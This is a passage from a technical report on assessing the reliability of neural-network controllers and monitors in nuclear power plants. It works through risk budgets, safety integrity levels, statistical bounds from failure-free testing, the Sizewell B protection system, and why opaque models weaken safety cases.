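|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

Adelard left the frequency of failures out of the table because it may be hard to determine for AI. For example, it may be very difficult to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data, and the rate can change whenever engineers retrain the model. A regulator can still use the ratings to decide which applications to take on first, and Adelard recommends going no further than limited control to begin with. But a controller that fails every day gets the same rating as one that fails once a century, so the regulator cannot use the table to judge whether either is good enough.

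### From a grade to a number

British owners sort safety functions into categories A, B and C, as ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) explains. The category depends mainly on the radiation dose that could follow if nothing performed the function, and on how often the plant needs it. Owners then put the equipment into Class 1, 2 or 3. The main equipment for a category A function goes into Class 1, and its backup normally goes into Class 2. For conventional equipment, each class has an expected numerical range of reliability. ONR wants owners to grade the function without a particular design in mind, so an owner should grade "keep the steam generators supplied with water" the same way whether a neural network or a simple controller performs it.

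Many other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. One part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes several ways to choose a level, depending on the industry. In the simplest case, engineers divide the tolerable accident rate by the rate expected without protection. Suppose a tank in a chemical works would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

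The table shows Pepperl+Fuchs's list of the bands for equipment that a plant needs at most once a year, next to the standard's bands for equipment used frequently or constantly. Pepperl+Fuchs is an equipment maker. The last column shows the ONR class with the same range of failures per demand.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | ONR class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 3 |
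| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A SIL means something different for a program than for a pump. Pumps wear out at rates their makers can measure, whereas software fails when conditions expose a mistake already in it. Developers therefore reach a higher SIL with stricter methods, such as static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that it has a given property. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that many of these methods do not work on trained models. A SIL 2 label on a neural network would therefore justify less confidence than the same label on a conventional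 program, unless its makers had other evidence to support it.

### A neural network that controls feedwater

Pumps send feedwater to the steam generators to replace the water that has boiled away. If they send too little, the steam generators start to dry out and the reactor loses its main way of getting rid of heat. Too much feedwater overcools the water going back to the reactor, which can raise the reactor's power. Suppose a neural network sets the flow. If it gets the flow badly wrong, it causes an upset, and the protection system has to trip the reactor and keep it cool.

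The allocation starts with a limit on the extra risk. The January 2018 revision of the US NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 has three bands for an increase in core damage frequency.

- Below 1 in a million per year, the increase is "very small". The NRC will consider the change even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total core damage frequency.
- Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, the owner must reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
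- Above 1 in 100,000 per year, the NRC would not normally consider the change.

Each limit for large early releases is ten times lower. All these limits are indicative, and the NRC looks more closely at a change that comes near one. Since June 2026, the NRC has had a separate guide for judging changes at some newer types of plant.

The example uses the strictest band, so the network's faults may add at most 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency. This is a tenth of the cap on all AI failures, so ten such functions would use it up. The guide covers the net effect of a whole change, so an owner who followed it exactly would also subtract the risk from any upsets the old controller caused and add any new risk from the sensors and wiring installed with the network.

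Now suppose that the protection system fails once in 100,000 upsets. If *f* is the number of upsets that the network causes in a year, then

*f* × 1/100,000 ≤ 1/1,000,000, so *f* ≤ 0.1

The network may cause one upset every ten years. The calculation is slightly cautious because it assumes that every unprotected upset damages the core, even though operators might still restore the water in time.

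How reliable the AI must be depends almost entirely on the protection system. ONR takes the same approach in its guidance on computer-based safety systems, which bases the reliability a system needs on the size of the hazard and on whether other independent systems do the same job.

| Protection fails | The AI may cause at most |
|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 upsets | 1 upset in 10 years |
| Once in 10,000 upsets | 1 upset in 100 years |
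| Once in 1,000 upsets | 1 upset in 1,000 years |
| Always (no credit for protection) | 1 upset in 1,000,000 years |

One upset in ten years is about a 1 in 88,000 chance per hour, slightly worse than the loosest SIL 1 figure. A decent ordinary control system could meet it. One upset in a million years is about a 1 in 9 billion chance per hour, roughly nine times stricter than the tightest SIL 4 figure. It is ten times stricter than the best ONR expects of Class 1 equipment in continuous operation, which is one failure in 100,000 years. ONR notes that control systems are often too complex for a high class to be practicable, and achieving one with a neural network will not be easier.

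The AI can have a lenient bar only because the protection system meets a very demanding one. The protection system's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is at the extreme end of Class 1. That rate must also hold for upsets caused by the AI, which depends on the plant's design keeping the AI's faults from affecting the protection system.

ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) suggests that claiming even as few as one upset in ten years may be ambitious for a new kind of controller. ONR does not normally expect control equipment to appear in the safety case as protection, and it credits such equipment with no better than about 0.1 failures a year, which is the figure the feedwater network needs. For novel or complex technology that could start an accident, ONR wants a figure pessimistic enough that experience would soon show if it were too low. Two years of commissioning without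 a failure could support a figure of 0.5 failures a year. At that rate, the feedwater network would add 5 in a million per year to core damage frequency, five times its allowance. By the same reasoning, a figure of 0.1 would require ten years without a failure.

Owners also cannot claim a lower failure rate for each action by dividing the system's rate among them. If a control system performs 100 different actions and fails once a year, ONR does not let the owner assume that each action fails once in 100 years, since a single "rogue" action could account for every failure. If the feedwater network also controlled nine other valves, some with weaker protection, the plant would need enough protection behind each valve to cope if all the network's faults affected that valve. The owner may spread the failures across actions only when adding up the plant's total risk, and only among actions with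 the same consequences and the same protection.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A network that detects faults can fail by missing a real one or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. It usually produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm or a trip. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but produces more false alarms. To choose well, engineers need to know how serious the consequences of each kind of error are.

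A false trip loses electricity and also adds a safety risk, because every trip, needed or not, relies on cooling equipment that could fail. Suppose that a station keeps its conventional protection and adds a second network, which monitors the feedwater readings and can trip the reactor through its own circuit breakers. The figures below are again invented.

- The station has one real upset a year.
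- In 5 upsets out of a million, the conventional system fails to trip the reactor.
- After 5 trips out of a million, the cooling fails. Together these make up the 1 in 100,000 used above.
- The new network can make up for a failed trip but not for failed cooling.

| Threshold | Failed trips it makes up for | False trips per year | Accidents prevented per million years | Accidents added per million years |
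|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| High | 60% | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |

An engineer who looked only at missed faults would wrongly choose the low threshold, at which the network misses fewer faults but causes more accidents than it prevents. At the high threshold, the network misses four in ten failed trips but still reduces accidents by two per million years.

Keeping false trips down to 0.2 a year is difficult because the plant is nearly always healthy, and each healthy minute could produce a false alarm. A network that checks the readings once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. Even if it judges 99.999 per cent of healthy minutes correctly, it will trip the reactor about five times a year for no reason. To meet the figure in the table, it can raise only one false alarm in about 2.6 million checks.

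An AI that only alerts the operators can have a lower threshold, since a false alert takes up their attention but doesn't test the cooling. Their attention is limited, though, and Adelard points out that frequent false positives can put stress on operators and other plant systems, and can undermine confidence in the AI. If nine in ten alerts are false, the crew may be slow to act on the real one.

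### Risk from AI outside the safety systems

An AI can add risk in the same way even if it has no connection to the reactor and its failure seems to have little or no direct effect on safety. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a system that analyses maintenance data from a station's turbine and decides which maintenance the station could cut. If it cuts too much, the turbine will have more needless trips. These can lead to reactor trips, each of which puts a demand on the safety systems.

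To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose turbine faults tripped the reactor once in five years before the AI arrived and once in two years afterwards. If the protection fails once in 100,000 trips, the extra 0.3 trips a year add 3 in a million per year to core damage frequency. That is three times the feedwater network's whole allowance, even though the AI sends no commands to anything. The station would also be slow to notice the increase, because at one trip every two years it still has about a 37 per cent chance of going two years without any.

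Adelard lists AI that predicts maintenance needs as an example of minimal safety risk, alongside chat assistants and systems that draw operators' attention to particular alarms. The listing applies only if the owner makes a solid argument that failures of the AI cannot interfere with safety functions. In the turbine case, the argument would have to trace the effects of a skipped inspection through a worn part and a turbine trip to a demand on the reactor's protection. Pointing out that no cable connects the AI to the reactor would not address these effects.

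Existing guidance already covers these effects. ONR says that faults in control systems should not cause an excessive number of demands on safety systems, and the NRC asks owners whether a change would make such demands more frequent. An owner who applies these tests to maintenance software may also find a benefit. If better maintenance cut turbine trips from one every five years to one every ten, it would lower core damage frequency by 1 in a million per year, enough to offset everything the feedwater network may add.

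### Model accuracy and system safety

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because a safe system and a dangerous one can have the same accuracy. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out the connection between model performance and safety for an aircraft warning system. A camera films the path ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network detects No Entry signs so that the crew can stop in time. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 occasions.

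The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more images. If *m* is the chance of a miss on any one image, the chance that the system misses the sign is

*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) · *m*<sup>*i*</sup> · (1 − *m*)<sup>12−*i*</sup>, for *i* from 7 to 12

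where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. With *m* at 0.1, *P* is about 5 in 100,000, comfortably inside the target. The network can miss the sign in as many as 12.4 per cent of images before the system reaches its limit. A model that is wrong one time in ten can thus be good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 times.

The number of images required also sets the balance between misses and false alarms. If one image were enough, the system would almost never miss a sign. But if the network wrongly detected a sign in 1 per cent of images of a clear taxiway, the system would raise a false alarm in about 11 per cent of 12-image sequences. Requiring six images would cut the false alarm rate to about one sequence in a billion.

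All of these figures depend on the network's errors on different images being independent. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000, low sun hides the sign in all 12 images. The system then misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target, however well the network performs on other approaches. Its accuracy on single images would fall only from 90 to 89.9 per cent, so a developer watching that score would see almost no change.

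Pai treats wrong outputs as random failures, although a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same input. The randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order and with different frequencies. Khlaaf objects to measuring software this way because a failure rate doesn't reveal the design flaw that causes the failures. Pai is right that a wrong answer has a frequency if the conditions that produce it have one, but that frequency depends on the network's surroundings as well as the network. A feedwater network that mishandles very cold water might run for decades without failing at a station in Florida and fail every winter at one in Finland, so the owner in Finland could not rely on the failure rate measured in Florida.

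Khlaaf also separates a system's safety from its success at its intended task. The feedwater network's task is to hold the water level near a target, and its developers might train it to keep the average error small. Safety has different requirements, such as never cutting the flow below what the reactor needs to stay cool. If the network sets the flow once a second, it produces about 315 million outputs in ten years. At an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent, about 315 of them are wrong. These errors would probably do no harm if they were spread over the decade, because the water level changes slowly and the next output would correct each one. If all 315 came in a row, the flow would be wrong for more than five minutes, and the protection system would probably have to act.

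## What testing and operating records can prove

The owner of the feedwater network has to show that the network will cause no more than one upset in ten years. The most direct way is to run or test it and count the failures. Even a record with no failures, the best possible result, supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

### From a clean record to a bound

Suppose that a protection system fails on any one demand with probability *p*, and that no demand affects the next. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Nobody knows *p*, but engineers can work out how large it could be before a clean record became surprising. If they count anything with less than a 5 per cent chance as surprising, the limit is the value of *p* for which

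(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 demands without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure probability is about 3 in 1,000. If 100 makers each submitted a system that fails 3 times in 1,000 demands, about five of the systems would get through all 1,000 without a failure. The bound does not mean that a system which passed has a 95 per cent chance of being better than 3 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on how many bad systems makers submit.

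The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 0.7 for 50 per cent. The table gives the approximate number of failure-free demands for each claim.

| Claimed failure probability | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the British regulator's guide for inspectors, asks for 95 to 99 per cent confidence when an owner justifies a particular piece of equipment, but accepts 50 per cent for the best estimates used in a plant-wide risk calculation. If an owner quotes a failure rate without its confidence level, readers can't tell whether it is based on 6,900 tests or 46,000.

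Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that a system that fails once during testing can still meet the 1 in 1,000 bound at 99 per cent confidence if it completes 6,636 demands in total, instead of the 4,603 required with no failures. But no regulator would license a reactor protection system with a known fault, so the makers have to repair the program and test it again. If they could retake the same test as often as they liked, even a poor system would eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright would therefore make the length of the second test depend on when the program failed in the first. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program would have to complete another 5,635 without failing. After a failure on the 4,602nd, it would need only 2,033 more. Their rule assumes that the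 repair does not introduce a new fault.

### How long the feedwater network would have to run

A controller works all the time, so engineers count years of operation instead of demands. If the network causes upsets at a rate *f* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e<sup>−*fT*</sup>. After *T* years without an upset, the 95 per cent upper bound on *f* is therefore about 3/*T*. The table applies this bound to the four limits that followed from different protection systems.

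| The AI may cause at most | Failure-free record needed | Time for all 94 American reactors to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 upset in 10 years | 30 reactor-years | 4 months |
| 1 upset in 100 years | 300 reactor-years | 3 years |
| 1 upset in 1,000 years | 3,000 reactor-years | 32 years |
| 1 upset in 1,000,000 years | 3,000,000 reactor-years | 32,000 years |

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s. If every reactor had used the same network from its first day, and the network had never caused an upset, the record would support a claim of at most about one upset per 6,700 reactor-years. The strictest limit in the table is 150 times lower than that rate.

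Operating records can demonstrate the most lenient limit, although the 30 years needed is most of a single station's working life. ONR's rule of thumb that ten failure-free years support a figure of 0.1 a year is easier to satisfy because it corresponds to only about 63 per cent confidence.

Counting outputs instead of years gives the same bound on the upset rate. If the network produces 315 million outputs in ten years without an upset, the bound is 3 in 315 million per output. Multiplying that by the 31.5 million outputs in a year gives 0.3 upsets a year, which is also 3 divided by ten years. Treating the outputs as independent trials also overstates the evidence, since an hour of steady running gives the network 3,600 nearly identical readings. Salako and Zhao (2022) show how assessors can allow for doubts about whether trials are independent, using a nuclear protection system as their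 example.

### The case against proving very high reliability by testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why this arithmetic makes the most demanding claims impossible to prove by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli worked at NASA, where the usual target was the one for airliners. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gives a typical requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see one copy of the system fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

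Makers usually repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend of improvement could replace the missing test time. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the makers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the airliner target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and leave behind those that rarely cause one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

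Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive new inputs. If a system receives a new input only once a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the airliner target in 16 days. A reactor protection system that acts once a year is in a similar position, because testers can run centuries' worth of demands in a few weeks. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone also has to check each answer.

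Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working. If a program has run for a time *t* without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about it should give it an even chance of running for another *t*. Ten years without a failure would therefore give the feedwater network a 50 per cent chance of ten more.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. A company might point out that its development method has produced a reliable system every time so far. If we again start with no opinion about how often the method works, the chance that the next system will succeed after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90 per cent, which leaves a one in ten chance that the ninth system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this figure is probably optimistic, since the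 new system may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

Neither paper claims that very reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by running many of them, and that evidence isn't available to someone who has to approve the first one.

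Some engineers reject the whole approach because they think it is impossible to establish a failure probability for design faults, and that demanding one invites self-delusion. Khlaaf's objection to measuring software by its failure rate is similar. Others have used the same impossibility to defend current practice in aviation, where regulators approve software because its makers followed the required methods. In their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that choosing between two sets of methods requires asking which one more often produces safe systems, and that this is a question about probability. This is a good reply, but answering that question takes data, and they complain that hardly anyone had collected any in 20 years. They also complain that engineers who rely on IEC 61508 still disagreed about how reliable a system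 built to a given SIL is.

The review upholds the paper's main conclusion but corrects a common misreading. Other writers had said that Littlewood and Strigini set fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, but the two had set none. What testers can show depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available. A protection system with a few lines of code is a very different case from a national air traffic control network.

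### Sizewell B

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to apply these arguments to a real reactor, Sizewell B on the Suffolk coast, whose primary protection system was to run on computers. Before the station opened, The Independent reported that official safety advisers feared that the software was too complex to be free of undetected design faults and that the secondary system might not be an adequate backup.

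The station's overall protection was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. The owner would have needed 46 million test demands without a failure to show this at 99 per cent confidence. Instead, the safety case divided the requirement between two systems, crediting the primary system with one failure in 1,000 demands and the secondary system with one in 10,000. Multiplied together, these rates give one in 10 million. ONR notes that the case relied on the secondary system being simple hardware with no software.

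That left a claim of 1 in 1,000 for the computers, which testers could check. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test a representative set of the equipment with a harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. A harness feeds a system artificial sensor signals and records its response. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports 5,000 simulated demands on the system, slightly more than the 4,603 that the rule requires. The tests used one of the system's four divisions, although in operation the four vote on whether to trip the reactor.

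Accounts differ on how much the tests counted towards the licence. Bishop and Povyakalo describe them as part of a programme the regulator required. Littlewood and Wright, describing what appears to be the same exercise without naming the reactor, say the owner volunteered it and the licence rested on qualitative arguments.

British practice now gives such tests a recognised but supporting role. Without a robust justification, ONR's guidance allows an owner to claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system. Even with one, the best claim it will normally accept for a single such system is 1 in 10,000. The protection in the feedwater example, which fails once in 100,000 upsets, could not therefore come from one computer-based system. The justification must include evidence that the makers worked to a high standard and independent checks of the finished product.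 In slides for an industry event, Kuball (2024), of the station owner EDF Energy, lists black-box testing as one of these checks, alongside code analysis, commissioning tests and records of earlier use. A research report published by ONR concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

Tests of this kind also find faults. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* describes a trial on turret-control software that had already been through the industry's standard tests. Randomly generated tests found every fault the standard tests had found, and some new ones. For the protection system at Hinkley Point C, now under construction, EDF planned 50,000 tests, enough to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence. When ONR (2024) inspected the project that March,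 engineers in Germany were putting an earlier version of the software through functional tests, which check that each function works as specified.

Canada's Darlington station relied more on other evidence. It has two computer-based shutdown systems, and Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, understood the claimed probability of failure on demand to be about 1 in 10,000 for each. Testing produced about 10,000 successful trips from randomly generated conditions. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a claim of only 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The engineers also rewrote the requirements in formal logic and analysed the code to find how failures could spread, which they could do only because the code was readable.

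### What changes with a neural network

The 3/*n* rule applies to a neural network as well as to a conventional program, because it doesn't depend on what is inside the system. But the tests must resemble the work, and ONR wants each kind of demand to appear in them as often as it does in service. Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a mismatch can weaken the bound. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Only six of those tests, or 0.2 per cent, cover the rarest kind.

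Now suppose that this kind turns out to make up 10.2 per cent of demands in service. Six passes in a row cannot rule out a 39 per cent failure rate on this kind, because a system with that rate would still pass all six about 5 per cent of the time. The bound for the whole system rises to 0.102 × 0.39, or about 4 in 100, which is 40 times worse, although the system has not changed. With an extra 300 tests of the rare kind, the bound would have only a little more than doubled.

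The remedy works if engineers know the kinds of demand to expect. For a conventional trip system, they can list these from the plant's design, such as loss of feedwater, a broken pipe or a stuck rod. A neural network may respond differently to two situations that an engineer would put in the same class. It might handle a loss of feedwater well at full power but badly at 60 per cent power with a slightly drifting temperature sensor. Engineers won't add tests for this combination if they don't know it matters.

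Conditions also change over several years as deposits build up in the steam generators, sensors age, and the owner replaces pumps and valves with slightly different models. A clean record from the first five years shows only how the network performed on the readings it received then. The same changes affect a PID controller, but engineers can calculate its limits in advance.

The natural response to drift is to retrain the network on recent data. But retraining can alter every adjustable number in the network, so in general the new version has to start its record from zero. When programmers repair a conventional program, they can often show which parts the change touches. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even then, a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount, and the only way to become confident in it is to run the program for a long time afterwards. If a station retrained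 its network every year, no version would ever have more than one year of experience. A year without an upset supports a bound of three upsets a year, and the station needs a bound one-thirtieth as high. An owner who never retrains keeps the record, but it becomes less relevant as the plant changes.

Stations could build up a record faster by pooling their experience. If all 94 American reactors ran the same version for a year without an upset, the bound would be about one upset in 31 years. But that figure is an average over the fleet. Suppose 30 stations pool one clean year each, 29 of them in warm places and one in Finland. The pooled bound is 0.1 upsets a year, exactly what the feedwater example allows. But only one of those years was in cold water, so the bound for the Finnish station alone is three a year. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert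 a reliability figure from one environment to another. Pooling also requires the stations to run identical copies, so a company that tuned the network to each plant could not pool the plants' records.

### A statistical certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to get a failure bound without waiting for an operating record. First, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable failure probability, and ε, the range of disturbances that the network must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate within that range. The network gets a certificate if the bound is no higher than δ.

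RoMA takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random disturbances. The network scores every possible answer for each copy, and RoMA records the highest score for a wrong one. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA fits the curve and estimates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. It can do this even if no failure occurred in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process for many inputs from the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

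The test results come from earlier work on the tools. For small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, other software could calculate the exact answer. RoMA came within 1 per cent of it in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models reading text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44 and 93.94 per cent of the altered texts would cause no failure, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84. These estimates were close, but the formal guarantee did not apply because the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution.

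These results show that RoMA can measure failure rates of around 6 per cent. Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic braking system for cars with a target of one failure in a billion. An error of 0.17 percentage points, the largest in the language test, is 1.7 million times that target. At such low rates the estimate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are hardly any data to check it. The braking example contains no measurements, and Levy and Perl leave a trial on a real system to future work.

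They also note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give it for their own target. gRoMA gets its margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution and is very cautious as a result. To keep the margin below one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would need about

4.6 / (2 × (10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images

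At a billion images a second, this would take 73 years. The simple rule for failure-free trials would need 4.6 billion images, so this part of the method greatly increases the number of images needed when the failure rate is very small. For a bound of 1 in 100, the method would need about 23,000 images, which is practical.

The certificate covers only disturbances no larger than ε. Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar inputs, drift and deliberate attacks, and they accept that random sampling could miss a narrow region where the network fails badly. They require a new certificate after any material update or change of use. gRoMA disturbs only inputs that the network already classifies correctly. If a network missed one pedestrian in 100 in clear pictures, the calculation would leave out the pictures with the missed pedestrians.

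They use aviation as their model and write, citing a 2011 source, that no airliner crash has ever been attributed to software certified under its main standard. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The software did what its specification required, so the claim may still be true if interpreted narrowly. But a certificate for small disturbances around correct readings would not have covered a completely wrong reading, and the same kind of certificate for the feedwater network would not cover one either.

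The division into two stages is still useful because an authority must publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone sees the test results, and the developer cannot adjust it afterwards. The tools are also quick enough to rerun after each round of retraining, whereas a new operating record takes too long to build up. An owner could use the tools to show that a new version of the feedwater network handles ordinary sensor noise at least as well as the old one.

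### Simulation as a source of trials

A simulator can run trials far faster than a plant can. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, one test rig can run 46,000 in about 320 days, and ten rigs can do it in about a month. Researchers at the University of Bristol modelled the protection computer itself in software so that testers could run many copies at once. A neural network is already software, so it is easy to copy. If each of 10,000 processors simulated the plant at 1,000 times its real speed, together they would cover the 3 million reactor-years needed for the strictest feedwater limit in under four months.

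In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has removed much of the old limit on test time. They say the doubt now concerns the test harness and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each response was right.

For a protection system, the oracle is fairly simple, because every simulated accident should end in a trip. For a controller, someone has to define what counts as a wrong flow. A flow 3 per cent too low may be harmless for a minute but dangerous after six hours, so the oracle has to track the consequences through the simulated plant. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles, but if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will provide evidence about that kind.

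The simulated plant must also produce readings that the real plant could produce, and produce them as often as the real plant would. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) makes this a condition of any reliability estimate. For rare accidents, nobody has enough real cases to check the frequencies.

Conditions missing from the simulator are a more serious problem than conditions simulated at the wrong frequency. Suppose that two feedwater sensors freeze at the same reading once in 1,000 years, that the simulator has no such fault, and that the network always mishandles it. The network could complete 3 million simulated years perfectly and still cause an upset every 1,000 years, a thousand times more often than the tests seem to show. To support a claim of one upset in a million years by simulation, engineers would have to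 be sure that the simulator omits no harmful condition that occurs more often than that. The risk is greater if the network learned its task in the same simulator, because it may depend on features that the real plant lacks.

The regulator, ONR, accepts statistical testing only for systems that act on demand, and requires every test to start from an identical state. Testers can reset a trip system after each simulated accident. But a controller's failures may depend on what it did hours earlier, so short tests from a fresh start could miss them.

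These objections carry less weight for the lenient limit of one upset in ten years. The simulator has to include the conditions a station meets every few years, and the station's logs record most of those. Engineers can replay the logged events, compare the simulated readings with the real ones and correct the model where they differ. They can also use the simulator to look for failures instead of counting successes. If a simulation shows the network shutting a valve when a sensor freezes, they have found a fault to fix, even if nobody knows how often sensors freeze.

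## Why opaque models weaken the other evidence

Conventional safety software cannot qualify on tests alone either, so British owners have to present a case in two parts, which ONR calls production excellence and independent confidence building. Much of the evidence comes from people who read the specification, the program and the records of how it was made, and they have far less to read when the program is a neural network.

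### The two-part case

Production excellence means the makers do every stage of the work well, from the first specification to commissioning. They follow accepted standards for safety software, run a quality management system and test every function. People outside the design team check the results. If a stage is weak, for example because the records for one module are missing, the owner has to do extra work to compensate for that weakness.

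A team independent of the supplier then examines the product, normally after the supplier has finished work on it, so that the checks apply to the version the plant will run. Wherever practicable, the team uses different methods from the supplier's, since the same tool would probably miss the same faults. For the most important systems, it also analyses the source code, tracing how data pass through it and checking what happens at the limits of each variable.

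Both parts have to be sound, although strength in one can reduce what ONR asks of the other. If the independent team finds many faults, the owner has to correct them and look for similar errors elsewhere, because the faults cast doubt on the process that let them through. The owner then has to repeat enough of the independent checks.

Suppose that good practice leaves a dangerous fault in 5% of systems, and that independent checks catch 90% of those systems. Then 0.5% of all systems enter service with a dangerous fault. That share would rise to 35% if neural networks raised the fault rate to 50% and cut the catch rate to 30%.

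These numbers are invented, and good real ones are scarce even for conventional software. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard, the consultancy behind the later *Route Map*, found several ways to read the two-part rule. Production excellence might show that the software is fit for its purpose, or only that its makers worked well. Adelard also found little theory connecting particular techniques to a failure rate. Engineers trust the techniques largely because of long experience with conventional programs, and they have much less with neural networks.

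### A leak monitor that learned the wrong sound

ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also by Adelard, explains why both parts of the case weaken for a trained model. An invented example shows how.

Suppose engineers at a station want a neural network to detect leaks from the sound of the pipework. Real leaks are rare, so they make their own by opening small drain valves during a shutdown, when the main pumps are off. They record 1,000 leaks this way and add 9,000 recordings of normal operation, with the pumps running. They train the network on 80 per cent of the recordings and test it on the rest, where it catches 198 of 200 leaks. But when a pipe leaks at full power, the network misses it, because it had learned to recognise the quiet of a shutdown rather than the sound of a leak.

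Adelard describes a similar mistake in medicine, where a network might learn to recognise a hospital's name on an X-ray because most of the positive examples came from that hospital.

A conventional safety program starts from a specification of what it should do for every input. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a leak by its sound, and Adelard notes that anyone who could would probably not need AI. The station's written requirement might be to report any leak above one litre a minute, but the network learned from recordings, which in effect became its specification. Those recordings included no leaks with the pumps running, and the test could not expose this gap because its recordings came from the same collection.

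The lack of a complete specification matters less for some jobs. Engineers can't state the ideal feedwater flow for every moment, but a minimum flow may cover most of the safety requirements.

Opaque models also make it difficult to trace a requirement to the part of the program that carries it out. If a conventional program should trip the reactor when pressure exceeds 160 bar, a reviewer can find the line that compares the pressure with 160 and see whether someone typed 610 instead. The leak monitor's mistake is spread over thousands of numbers, none of which looks wrong. Static analysis can still show that the code that runs the network will not crash, but it cannot distinguish a good network from a faulty one, because the same code runs both.

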